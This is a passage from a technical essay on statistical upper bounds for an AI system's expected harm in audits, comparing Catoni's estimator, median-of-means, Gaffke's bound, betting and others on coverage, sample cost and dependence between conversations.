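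All these estimates also depend on the confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, for example, an extreme loss of 1,000 counts as about 570 with the least damping instead of 680. Devroye and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't avoid this dependence without knowing the variance to within a constant factor. When the variance is known, Catoni's simplest way to avoid it is to set α = √(2/(nv)), but the radius at 95% confidence then rises from 0.173 to 0.20, and at stricter levels it grows in proportion to log(1/δ) instead of its square root.

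### Better influence functions and other extensions

Catoni found a suitable ψ by ingenuity. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, instead look for the ψ that makes a given error least likely. They show that this is a convex optimization problem, and that searching over all possible functions reduces to searching over two numbers. The best functions lie between two logarithmic curves, much like the ones Catoni assumed.

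For a variance of at most σ², their estimator is too low by more than Δ with probability at most

(1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2).

They also prove that, for a fixed Δ, no estimator of any kind can make this probability shrink at a faster exponential rate as n grows. Setting the expression equal to δ gives a radius of

σ√(δ^(−2/n) − 1).

In the audit example, this radius differs from Catoni's by less than 0.02%. The improvement matters only for tiny samples. The radius is about 10% smaller with 20 observations and 26% smaller with 10. A better ψ therefore won't give a much lower bound on harm at a realistic sample size.

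The optimality result covers variables that can take either sign, but harm scores are never negative. A method that made full use of non-negativity might therefore improve somewhat on 0.173, since the floor calculated earlier for harm scores was 0.122.

Other versions of Catoni's estimator work when the variance may be infinite. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups replaced the x²/2 in ψ with a multiple of |x|^p, with p between 1 and 2, and obtained a radius of order (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p). Aminian's bound for the plain average has the same rate. Van Parys and Zwart prove that the best constant these groups found can't be improved when δ is small.

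An evaluator who wants to monitor the bound as data arrive can use the method in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*. It varies α between conversations, choosing each value using only earlier data, and applies Ville's inequality to the product of the exponential factors. With careful tuning, the width shrinks at the fastest possible rate, √(log log n / n). Ordinary Chebyshev intervals don't work for this because an evaluator who keeps recomputing them is certain to eventually get one that misses the true mean.

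The losses don't have to be independent, as long as each one, given everything before it, has the same mean and a variance below the ceiling. In simulations, the intervals were nearly as narrow as the best ones for light-tailed data. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) strengthens the finite-variance result and adds confidence sequences for data with infinite variance.

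### When the second moment is a guess

The bounds in this section require M to be at least as large as the true second moment. If an evaluator estimates M from a pilot run of the audit system, and that run contains no extreme loss, M is about 0.02 instead of 50. The radius is then 0.0035, and the most common audit sample gives a bound of 0.023, nearly the same wrong answer as the normal approximation.

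The table shows how M affects the audit example. The third column is the bound on the most common sample, which is the same for both estimators. The Catoni columns are for the least damping.

| Assumed M | A loss of 1,000 counts as (Catoni) | Bound | Coverage, plain average | Coverage, Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 678 | 0.193 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 390 | 0.075 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
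| 1 | 236 | 0.044 | 39% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 56 | 0.023 | 39% | about 0% |

When M is far too low, Catoni's estimator does worse than the plain average. With the plain average, a single extreme loss lifts the bound above 0.07, so the test gives the right answer whenever the sample contains one. With Catoni's estimator, a low M makes α too large, so the damping removes most of the extreme loss, and the radius is too small to compensate. At M = 0.02, the sample would need nine extreme losses for the bound to reach the true mean. An evaluator who isn't sure of M should therefore prefer the plain average, or at least report it next to the damped estimate.

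In the second row, M is ten times too low, and the bound still holds only because the audit system's routine losses happen to raise the average by just enough. Consider instead a system that causes a loss of 900 once in 16,200 conversations and no other harm. Its second moment is also 50, and its expected harm is 0.056. With M = 5, a harmless sample gives a bound of 0.055, which is too low. Since 54% of samples are harmless, coverage is only 46%.

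Setting M too high is a much less serious mistake. The radius grows with the square root of M, so an evaluator who doubles M to be safe raises the bound on the most common sample from 0.19 to 0.26. Offsetting the increase in the radius would take twice as many conversations.

The evaluator can also turn the calculation around and report how large the second moment could be before the certificate failed. For a limit L on expected harm, the answer is

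M = n(L − x̄)²/(2 log(1/δ)).

On the most common audit sample, a limit of 0.25 holds if the second moment is at most 88, which allows losses of 1,000 as often as once in 11,300 conversations. A limit of 0.1 requires a second moment of at most 10.7, which allows such losses no more than once in about 94,000 conversations. A regulator may well be able to judge whether a serious harm could occur that often, even without an opinion about second moments.

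## Median-of-means and its downward bias on skewed harm

Unlike Catoni's estimator, median-of-means doesn't need a variance ceiling to produce an estimate, but the evaluator still needs one to calculate the radius. On harm scores the estimate is usually too low, so the upper confidence bound is reliable only if the radius is large enough to make up the difference.

### The algorithm and the proof

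1. Choose the number of blocks, k, from the error probability δ.
2. Divide the n scored outputs at random into k blocks of m = n/k outputs, discarding any left over.
3. Average the losses in each block and take the median of the k averages.

The random division matters when the outputs arrive in some order, such as by topic, because blocks cut from a sorted list would have different means. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also uses random division. The evaluator should draw the division only once, because reshuffling until the median looks low would invalidate the guarantee.

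Lugosi and Mendelson prove the guarantee in two steps. A block average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, so the probability of this is at most

P(Binomial(k, 1/4) ≥ k/2) ≤ e^(−k/8),

where the last step is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this at most δ. Since m = n/k, the radius 2σ/√m becomes

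σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

For δ = 0.05 this means 24 blocks and a radius of 9.8σ/√n. The proof uses more blocks than this δ requires. An exact binomial calculation gives a failure probability of at most 0.7% with 24 blocks and shows that 11 blocks are enough for 5%, which would reduce the radius by about a third.

Median-of-means is designed for confidence levels much stricter than 95%. At 95%, its radius is more than twice what Chebyshev's inequality gives for the plain average, and it becomes smaller only when the error probability δ is below about 0.6%. When δ is one in a million, the radius is 21σ/√n for median-of-means and 1,000σ/√n for Chebyshev.

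### The audit example

With 10,000 conversations, each of the 24 blocks contains 416 and has about a 2% chance of containing an extreme loss. Such a block averages about 2.4, while the others average about 0.02. Extreme losses affect the median only if about half of the blocks contain one, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate is therefore about 0.02 in practically every sample, including samples that contain an extreme loss.

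Whether the upper bound is valid depends on the σ in the radius.

| Value used for σ | Bound, no extreme loss in sample | Bound, one extreme loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, 7.07 | 0.71 | 0.71 | practically 100% |
| Standard deviation of the whole sample | 0.03 | 1.0 | 39% |
| Median of the blocks' standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.03 | practically 0% |

The method in the third row makes the scale as robust as the estimate, but it is worse than the normal approximation, which at least gives a high enough bound when the sample contains an extreme loss. Even with 100,000 conversations, its coverage is below 0.1%, compared with 87.5% for the normal bound. The median block typically contains an extreme loss only after about 330,000 conversations, when the whole sample contains about 17.

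As with Catoni's estimator, an upper bound on the kurtosis would make it safe to estimate the variance from a large enough sample. For a block-based estimate, the condition in Devroye and colleagues' proof requires roughly 21 million conversations in the audit example.

### Why the estimate is too low

When a few losses are much larger than the rest, most blocks contain none of them and average below μ, while the other blocks average far above it. The mean of the block averages is still μ, but their median is one of the low values. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) describes this gap between the mean and the median as the main source of the method's bias.

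The audit example only partly shows the problem, because most of its samples contain no extreme loss for any method to detect. A system that causes a loss of 200 once in 800 conversations, and no other harm, shows it more clearly. Its expected harm is 0.25 and its second moment is again 50. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains 12.5 of these losses on average, and the plain average is usually close to 0.25. But only about 41% of blocks contain such a loss, so the median of the block averages is exactly 0 in more than three quarters of samples.

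If the evaluator also estimates the scale from the median block, the upper bound is 0 in all of those samples, so the evaluator certifies that the system causes no serious harms despite having seen about a dozen. The bound's coverage is below 25%, compared with 93% for the normal approximation.

The direction of this error matters more for a harm limit than for most uses of the method. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2025) points out that the usual optimality results treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, whereas a decision maker mainly needs protection against being too optimistic. If the data were skewed the other way, as with revenue subject to rare large losses, the same bias would make the estimate too high.

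### When the radius covers the bias

The median-of-means radius already covers the downward bias, because the proof makes no assumption about skewness. The median of any distribution is within one standard deviation of its mean, so the typical block average is at most σ/√m below μ, and the radius is twice that. In the audit example, the bias is about 0.05, the largest possible bias is 0.35, and the radius is 0.69. For the system with losses of 200, the bound is at least 0.69, well above the true mean of 0.25, even when the median block average is 0.

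But the evaluator loses this protection by changing the radius, most obviously by replacing σ with an estimate from the sample. Hammouda and colleagues' interval compensates for a low estimate by enlarging the estimate, but only if the evaluator supplies a lower limit on the effective sample size. A variance ceiling taken from a pilot run without extreme losses has the same effect as estimating σ from the sample. Publishing the median with no radius is worse. Even a radius with the true σ can be too small if its constant comes from a large-sample approximation, as discussed below.

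### Why harm scores don't need blocks

Median-of-means protects against errors in both directions, but an upper bound on harm only needs protection against estimates that are too low. The plain average already provides that protection, and its radius in the audit example is 0.17, about a quarter of the 0.69 for median-of-means.

A one-sided analysis of median-of-means narrows but doesn't close the gap. Eshima and colleagues replace Chebyshev's inequality in the first step of the proof with the previous section's one-sided bound for the plain average. At 95% confidence, their version requires 21 blocks and gives a radius of 0.54.

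Another of their formulas, which holds for any odd number of blocks from three upward, shows how much the division into blocks widens the radius. For the audit example, the radius is 0.25 with three blocks, 0.30 with five and 0.55 with 21. The plain average, which is the same as using one block, gives 0.17. Adding blocks makes the dangerous error harder to rule out because each block gets smaller and the median moves further from the mean.

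A few extreme losses hardly affect the median-of-means bound. This helps when the plain average would make a safe system fail, but the two bounds are too far apart here for that to matter. The audit system's sample would need at least six extreme losses for the plain average to give a bound above 0.71, which happens in about one in 70,000 samples.

Lugosi and Mendelson present a result by Minsker and Strawn for losses with a finite third moment, in which the bias appears as a separate term proportional to the skewness times k/n, where k is the number of blocks. An evaluator can keep this term small compared with the ordinary sampling error by choosing k to be at most 2√n divided by the skewness. In the audit example, this limit is 1.4, which allows only one block.

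### Why the estimate depends on the confidence level

The number of blocks depends on δ, so the estimate changes with the confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, the method needs 56 blocks instead of 24. Each block then has 178 conversations, and the probability that it contains an extreme loss falls from 2% to 0.9%.

No other estimator avoids this dependence when the variance is unknown. The proof by Devroye and colleagues uses counts of rare events. Suppose that in a sample of size n, system A causes one harmful event on average and system B causes c. If a sample contains exactly c events, their positions don't indicate which system produced them. B produces exactly c events fairly often, so an estimator that is accurate for B at a moderate confidence level must usually report about c/n on such samples. But A also produces c events with probability 1/(e × c!), and its true mean is 1/n. The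 estimator is therefore badly wrong for A more often than a very strict confidence level allows. To be accurate for A at the strict level, it would have to report a value near 1/n on these samples, which would make it wrong for B.

This impossibility applies to very wide ranges of confidence levels. An evaluator who wants both 95% and 99% bounds can use the 37 blocks that 99% requires for both, which makes the radius at the 95% level 24% larger.

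If the evaluator knows the variance to within a constant factor, a single estimator can work for nearly the whole range of confidence levels. Devroye and colleagues compute intervals for error probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Starting from the strictest, they add less strict intervals while all of them share a point, then report the midpoint of the overlap. The constants are large, so even with σ known exactly, the guaranteed error in the audit example is about 3.4 at 95% confidence, nearly five times the radius with 24 blocks. An evaluator who certifies one limit at one confidence level can fix δ in advance instead.

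### When the variance is infinite

If losses have a finite mean but an infinite variance, Chebyshev's inequality no longer applies to the blocks. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026), a paper on setting prices between buyers and sellers, gives a short proof that only replaces the first step. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* assumes a ceiling M_p on the mean of |X − μ|^p, for some p above 1 and at most 2. The von Bahr-Esseen inequality then limits the same moment of the block average to 2M_p × m^(1−p). By Markov's inequality, a block average misses μ by more than

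(8M_p)^(1/p) × m^(−(p−1)/p)

with probability at most 1/4. The binomial step doesn't change.

With k proportional to log(1/δ), the error is of order (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p), the same optimal rate as for the plain average. For p = 1.5, M_p is about 1.62 in the audit example, and the radius with 24 blocks is 0.74, compared with 0.13 for the plain average under nearly the same assumption.

The median-of-means estimate requires neither p nor M_p. In their comparison of methods, van Parys and Zwart consider this its main advantage, since Catoni-type estimators need both. This helps someone who wants an estimate with an error of the right order. But to calculate the radius of an upper confidence bound, the evaluator still has to supply p and M_p.

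### Versions with better constants

The factor √32 in the radius is much larger than the √2 that Catoni's estimator achieves. Minsker (2022), in *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants*, shows that most of the difference comes from the simple proof used to derive the bound. In large samples, the constant for ordinary median-of-means is √π, which would reduce the radius in the audit example from 0.69 to 0.22.

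Large samples here means samples in which even the average of one block is nearly normal. Minsker measures the distance from normality with

g(m) = E[ξ² min(|ξ|, √m)]/√m,

where ξ is the loss measured in standard deviations from the mean. The better constant requires k × g(m)² to be small compared with log(1/δ). In the audit example, g is almost exactly 1 for blocks of 416, so k × g² is about 24 and log(1/δ) is 3. For g to fall to 0.1, each block would need about two million conversations.

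Using the better constant too early can produce false certificates even if the evaluator knows σ. For the system with losses of 200, the median of the block means is usually 0, so adding 0.22 gives a bound below the true mean of 0.25.

Minsker also analyzes a version that takes the median of the averages of all possible blocks of m observations, so the result doesn't depend on how the sample is divided. In large samples, its variance is σ² instead of (π/2)σ², so the ordinary version needs about 57% more data for the same accuracy. The constant in its radius is the ideal √2 if the distribution is continuous and has slightly more than 2.6 finite moments, but harm scores with thousands of exact zeros don't meet the continuity condition.

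Averaging over all possible blocks removes the randomness of dividing the sample, but Minsker notes that the estimate is still biased when the distribution is not symmetric. With blocks of 416, this estimate is exactly 0 whenever the sample contains 16 or fewer losses of 200, which happens in 87% of samples.

The 2023 version divides the data into small blocks, averages every combination of a fixed number of blocks, and takes the median of those averages. It achieves the constant √2 for any distribution with slightly more than two finite moments, continuous or not. Calculating it exactly is usually impossible because there are too many combinations. For example, there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to choose 10 blocks out of 240. Minsker suggests using randomly selected combinations instead, but notes that the sharp guarantee hasn't been proved for this method. The guarantee also contains error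 terms that depend on the unknown distribution, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how much to add to the estimate at a particular sample size.

### What the method is good for

Median-of-means can resist corrupted scores. If an automatic judge mistakenly gives one harmless conversation a loss of 1,000, the error affects only one of the 24 blocks, and the median hardly moves. Even 11 such errors can't raise the median above the highest average among the unaffected blocks.

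This resistance has a limit that more data can't remove. Wang and colleagues allow an adversary to change a fraction ε of the scores after seeing the whole sample, and prove that the extra error is at most of order σ√ε. No method can improve on this order, as the audit example shows. Extreme losses make up 1/20,000 of all conversations, so someone who could change that fraction of the scores could erase every extreme loss. This would remove 0.05 from expected harm, which equals σ√ε for that fraction. The method also can't distinguish a false score of 1,000 from a true one, so the evaluator should still read every conversation with a very high score.

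Median-of-means is also reasonable for ranking systems by their routine harm. If an evaluator tests two identical copies of the audit system, their samples contain different numbers of extreme losses about 53% of the time, and their plain averages then differ by roughly 0.1 or more. Their medians-of-means are almost always close. However, the audit system would also tie with a much safer system that has the same routine losses and no extreme ones, so the ranking needs a separate count of severe events.

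Simulations on skewed data give some support for block methods as estimators. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) compared several estimators on Pareto data with finite variance. The median of the individual observations did far worse than the other estimators because of its bias. Median-of-means was slightly less accurate than two Bayesian variants, which outperformed the plain average once the data became more skewed. But the comparison used squared error, which penalizes an overestimate of harm as much as an underestimate.

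No published evaluation of an AI system seems to use median-of-means to bound harm. An evaluator with a well-supported ceiling on the variance could get a valid bound from it, but the plain average would give a tighter one from the same ceiling. Median-of-means makes more sense when the evaluator also has reason to think that a few scores are badly wrong. The number of blocks then has to allow for the corrupted ones. If up to three of the 24 blocks may be corrupted, nine bad averages among the other 21 are enough to spoil the median, and the proof's probability of 1/4 per block no longer guarantees that the risk of this is below 5%.

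## Coverage and sample cost of the bounds compared

With 10,000 conversations, every valid bound was well above the audit system's true expected harm of 0.07. The bounds all fall with more data, but at very different rates. An evaluator planning a test therefore needs to know how many conversations each method takes to certify a given limit, and how likely an acceptable system is to pass.

### Conversations needed to certify a limit

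Suppose a regulator requires expected harm of at most 0.1. The system under test has the audit example's routine losses but no extreme ones, so its expected harm is 0.02. The sample average will be close to 0.02, and a method can certify the system once its radius has shrunk to 0.08. For the plain average with a second-moment ceiling M, the radius is √(2M log(1/δ)/n), which reaches 0.08 at

n = 2M log(1/δ)/0.08².

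With M = 50, this is about 47,000 conversations. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods. All of them also assume independent conversations.

| Method | What the evaluator must justify | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke's bound | Cap of 1,000 | 37,000 |
| Betting at the full stake | Cap of 1,000 | 37,000 |
| Counting in two bands, uneven split of δ | Cap of 1,000, with bands and split fixed in advance | 39,000 |
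| Counting in two bands, equal split | Cap of 1,000, with bands fixed in advance | 47,000 |
| Plain average or Catoni | Second moment of at most 50 | 47,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Cap of 1,000 | 109,000 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | Variance of at most 50 | 750,000 |
| Hoeffding | Cap of 1,000 | 234 million |

At exactly these sample sizes, the system passes about half the time because the number of routine losses varies. With Gaffke's bound, adding just 600 conversations raises the chance of passing to 95%. Median-of-means would need only about 344,000 conversations if the evaluator used the 11 blocks that an exact binomial calculation allows.

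A bound that needs few samples is useless if it lacks coverage. Under the normal approximation, this system would pass after two harmless conversations, because the sample mean and standard deviation would both be 0.

### Gaffke's bound

The method in the top row is new to this comparison. Norbert Gaffke proposed it in 2005, and Learned-Miller and Thomas later rediscovered it. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) described it as remarkably tight but listed it among the bounds that nobody had proved valid. Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in 2026.

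The evaluator adds one imaginary loss, equal to the cap B, to the n real ones. Each of the n + 1 losses then gets a random weight, which is an independent draw E from an exponential distribution with mean 1, divided by the total of all the draws. The losses stay fixed while the weights vary, and the bound is the 95th percentile of the weighted average

(B × E₀ + X₁ × E₁ + … + Xₙ × Eₙ)/(E₀ + E₁ + … + Eₙ).

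The imaginary loss allows for extreme harm that the sample missed. If the sample contains no extreme loss, nearly all the variation comes from E₀, which exceeds 3.00 with probability 5%, so the bound is about 3.00 × B/n above the average. If the sample contains one real loss at the cap, nearly all the variation comes from two weights, and the 95th percentile of their sum is 4.74. With two real losses at the cap, three weights contribute, and the percentile is 6.30. For 10,000 conversations with the usual routine losses, the bounds are about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.65 with zero, one and two losses at the cap. Betting with 90% of the maximum stake gives 0.35, 0.61 and 0.86.

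Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that Gaffke's bound is never higher than a betting bound with a constant stake, even if the best constant stake is chosen in hindsight. For 0/1 losses, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound. They also construct a valid interval that is sometimes slightly shorter than Gaffke's, but the improvement makes little practical difference.

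The evaluator doesn't have to choose a stake or any bands, which removes a source of error and temptation. However, the evaluator must fix the sample size in advance, so betting is still better for someone who wants to stop early.

### How the cost depends on the cap, the limit and δ

The gap g between the limit and the routine harm is 0.08 in the example above. As long as the sample contains no extreme loss, Gaffke's bound and full-stake betting need about B log(1/δ)/g conversations. Maurer and Pontil's bound needs slightly more than 7B log(2/δ)/(3g). The plain average needs 2M log(1/δ)/g², so halving the gap quadruples the number of conversations instead of doubling it.

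| Change | Gaffke | Plain average, known second moment | Maurer and Pontil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,000 | 47,000 | 109,000 |
| Limit of 0.2 | 17,000 | 9,000 | 48,000 |
| Limit of 0.05 | 100,000 | 333,000 | 294,000 |
| Cap of 10,000, M still 50 | 374,000 | 47,000 | 1,081,000 |
| 99% confidence | 58,000 | 72,000 | 157,000 |

A bound that assumes a second-moment ceiling of 50 needs fewer conversations than one that assumes a cap of 1,000 when the gap is above 0.1, and more when it is below 0.1. This is why the plain average compared so well at 10,000 conversations and compares less well here. At a limit of 0.05, it needs even more conversations than Maurer and Pontil's bound.

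Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes roughly 50% more samples, while raising the cap on losses tenfold takes ten times as many. Debate about how large a test should be should therefore focus mostly on the worst possible loss.

### When losses are moderate

The ranking changes completely if the worst loss isn't far above the typical one. Suppose 4% of conversations have a loss of 5 on a ten-point rubric, the rest have 0, and the limit is 0.22. The expected harm is then 0.2, the second moment is 1, and the standard deviation is about 0.98.

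| Method | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, for comparison | 6,500 |
| Gaffke | 7,800 |
| Counting, with bands ending at 5 and 10 | 13,500 |
| Plain average, second moment known to be at most 1 | 15,000 |
| Betting at the best constant stake | 15,300 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 25,600 |
| Median-of-means, variance known | 230,000 |
| Hoeffding | 374,000 |
| Betting at the full stake | Never |

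In a sample this large, the terms that depend on the cap are small, so the number of samples a method needs depends mainly on the multiple of σ/√n it adds. That multiple is 1.645 for the normal approximation, and Ming and colleagues prove that the multiple for Gaffke's bound approaches the same value. The multiple is 2.45 for the plain average when the squared mean is small, 2.72 for Maurer and Pontil, and 9.8 for median-of-means.

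Full-stake betting was among the methods that needed the fewest samples for rare harm, but here each loss of 5 roughly halves the gambler's wealth, so the bound never falls below about 0.27, however large the sample. The best stake is only about 19% of the maximum. Counting has a similar weakness if the bands don't fit the data. If the lower band ended at 6 instead of 5, the bound could never fall below 6 × 0.04 = 0.24, and the system would always fail.

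### The chance that an acceptable system passes

The sample sizes above are for a system that never causes an extreme loss. A system that occasionally causes one may still be well within the limit, and a test that usually fails such a system is poor even if it never passes a dangerous one.

Suppose extreme losses of 1,000 occur with probability q = 1/200,000. The expected harm is then 0.025, a quarter of the limit. An evaluator who scores 38,500 conversations and bets at the full stake will pass the system only if no extreme loss appears, which has probability

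(1 − q)^n = (1 − 1/200,000)^38,500 ≈ 82%.

More testing makes this worse. With 100,000 conversations, the probability falls to 61%, because a single extreme loss ruins the gambler for good.

With a larger sample, a system can pass under Gaffke's bound despite one extreme loss. With 61,000 conversations, it passes if the sample contains at most one extreme loss, which happens 96% of the time. A gambler who hedges by staking 90% of the maximum needs about 75,000 conversations to tolerate one extreme loss, and the system then passes in about 95% of tests. But the gambler can stop after about 42,000 conversations if no extreme loss has appeared by then, which is usually the case.

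The audit system is less likely to pass because its expected harm of 0.07 is close to the limit. Its chance of passing is 15% with 38,500 conversations and full-stake betting, and 19% with 61,000 conversations and Gaffke's bound. The evaluator would need about 500,000 conversations to raise that chance to 82%, and the test would then allow up to 29 extreme losses. A developer whose system is this close to the limit may find it easier to make the system safer than to prove that it is safe enough.

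### Published comparisons

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compares coverage and width most directly. For data that take the values 0, ½ and 1, it computes the exact coverage of two-sided 95% intervals by going through every possible sample, and repeats this for a grid of 3,321 combinations of probabilities. The table gives the lowest coverage on the grid and the average width as a share of the range from 0 to 1.

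| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Width, n = 10 | Width, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Abraham attributes the betting interval's 94.6% coverage to numerical approximation. Gaffke's interval is the shortest of the valid ones and only slightly wider than Student's t.

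The coverage of Student's t falls as low as 31.4% at 30 observations because many samples miss the rare outcome. The rarest outcome on the grid has a probability of 1/80, and 30 observations have a 31.4% chance of including it. When they don't, every observation is the same, so the interval has no width and misses the mean. A finer grid would include rarer outcomes and lower the minimum further, so the worst-case coverage at that sample size is below 31.4%.

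Ming and colleagues compared Gaffke's interval with one based on a version of the Berry-Esseen theorem, using six distributions and samples of 25 to 1,000. For 0/1 data with a 10% rate and 1,000 observations, Gaffke's interval had 95.7% coverage and a width of 0.038, while the Berry-Esseen interval had 99.9% coverage and a width of 0.070. Across all cases, the Berry-Esseen interval was 1.2 to 4.4 times as wide as Gaffke's, but Ming and colleagues warn that their approximate calculation exaggerates the difference.

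Empirical Bernstein bounds do badly in small samples in other studies too. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, simulated 4,000 audits in each of 36 settings, and an interval of this type had at least 99.98% coverage in every setting. Its width ranged from 0.40 to 2.17 times that of another distribution-free interval. With 200 observations, it was 23% narrower on a low-variance population but 62% wider on a population split between the two extreme values. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found an empirical Bernstein interval more than twice as wide as Student's t at 2,000 observations. The ratio falls to 1.51 in very large samples, where the empirical Bernstein interval, the valid method, still needs about 2.3 times as much data to match the width of Student's t.

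Kuchibhotla and Zheng tested bounds that hold at every sample size on 1,000 simulated sequences, each with 20,000 observations of 0/1 data with a 10% rate of ones. Each method missed the true mean at some point in at most 0.3% of sequences, although 5% was allowed. Bounds this conservative require extra observations, but a sharper formula can reduce the number. In a separate test that stopped once the estimated mean was accurate to within 10%, their bounds based on Bentkus's inequality needed 66% to 86% as many observations as the next best method.

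Heavy tails on both sides of the mean do little to reduce coverage. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that Student's t tends to cover the mean more often than the nominal rate when the data are symmetric with heavy tails. Owen likewise found that it did well on symmetric heavy-tailed data and poorly on skewed data. A simulation with symmetric outliers is therefore weak evidence about coverage on harm scores, which have only one long tail.

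Ming and colleagues tested skewed, unbounded data, but for the opposite task of showing that a mean is above a limit. That task needs no cap on losses if they can't be negative. With 30 observations and a mean 20% above the limit, Gaffke's test detected the excess 19% of the time for exponential data, but only 6% for a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. When the mean equaled the limit, it raised a false alarm in 2.7% of exponential samples and 1.6% of Pareto samples. A small test can therefore rarely prove that a system with heavy-tailed harm is too dangerous, so failing to prove it is only weak evidence of safety.

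None of these studies tested a case nearly as extreme as the audit example, in which a loss 1,000 times the routine one has a probability of 1 in 20,000. They also didn't test Catoni's estimator or median-of-means. Hammouda and colleagues used harder mixtures, on which Student's t and a block-based interval lost coverage, but they didn't test any method that relies on a cap. The sample sizes in the earlier tables come from formulas, and nobody seems to have checked them by simulation on real harm scores.

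### When conversations are not independent

Every bound here loses its guarantee if the conversations are related. Evaluators often draw several responses to the same prompt or write many versions of one prompt, and such responses tend to be harmful or harmless together. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* also warns that shared authorship or a common origin of the prompts can invalidate exact counting.

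Survey statisticians measure the damage with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations from each source and ρ is the correlation between losses from the same source. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would estimate the mean equally well.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two capability benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each grade-school math problem, made by changing details in a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

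The correlation within templates was about 0.74. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Other sources are much less uniform. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

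We can't correct for this using the evaluated sample alone when it has few sources. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, and its coverage was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average score. This didn't work for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, none of which also appears in the main evaluation.

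A pilot is less useful for rare harms because it would mostly measure how routine losses cluster, and extreme losses may cluster far more strongly. Suppose extreme losses occur once in 10,000 conversations, so that the expected harm is 0.12 and the system should fail. With 38,500 independent conversations, the system has about a 2% chance of showing no extreme loss and passing. Now suppose the evaluator uses 3,850 prompts with ten responses each, and one prompt in 10,000 triggers an extreme loss every time, while no others do. The sample has a 68% chance of containing none of these prompts, so the system usually passes, whichever valid bound the evaluator uses.

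Weaker correlation between extreme losses within a prompt raises the chance of passing by less. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers an extreme loss in a tenth of its responses, the correlation is about 0.1 and the chance of passing is 8%. The design effect of 1.9 would suggest 13%, but it is only a rough guide here because it describes the variance of an average rather than the probability of missing a rare event.

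A safer remedy is to average the ten losses for each prompt and treat each average as one observation. The averages are independent if the prompts are, and they have the same mean and cap as the individual losses. Any of the bounds is then valid, with n equal to the number of prompts. The evaluator now needs 37,000 prompts where the cost table lists 37,000 conversations, and extra responses to each prompt can't make up for having fewer prompts. If the prompts come from templates, the evaluator should average the losses within each template instead, using the same number of conversations from each.

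*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that when observations have different means, the theorem behind Gaffke's bound doesn't apply to their average. It guarantees only that an upper bound on harm covers the smallest mean. An evaluator who tests a fixed number of prompts from each of several categories could therefore have a guarantee for only the safest category. Drawing every prompt at random from the whole mix solves the problem, because each loss then has the same mean. The plain average with a second-moment ceiling still works when the number of prompts per category is fixed.

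### Choosing a method

The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the data. *CleanScore* notes that picking the narrower of two valid 95% intervals doesn't give a valid 95% interval, and the same applies to picking the lower of two upper bounds. An evaluator who wants to use two methods can assign δ/2 to each.

- With a defensible cap and a fixed number of conversations, use Gaffke's bound. For 0/1 losses, this is ordinary exact counting.
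- With a cap and a wish to stop early or to keep monitoring after release, use betting, at a stake low enough to survive an extreme loss.
- If the certificate should also state how often severe harm occurs, count in bands. When nearly all the uncertainty is about rare extreme losses, this costs little more than Gaffke's bound if the bands and the split of δ are well chosen. When losses are moderate, it can cost much more, as in the rubric example. The frequency bounds hold even if the cap is wrong.
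- With no cap but good evidence that very large losses are very rare, use the plain average with a second-moment ceiling. If the ceiling is well supported, Catoni's estimator makes a safe system less likely to fail.
- If a few scores may be badly wrong and the evaluator can defend a variance ceiling, consider median-of-means.
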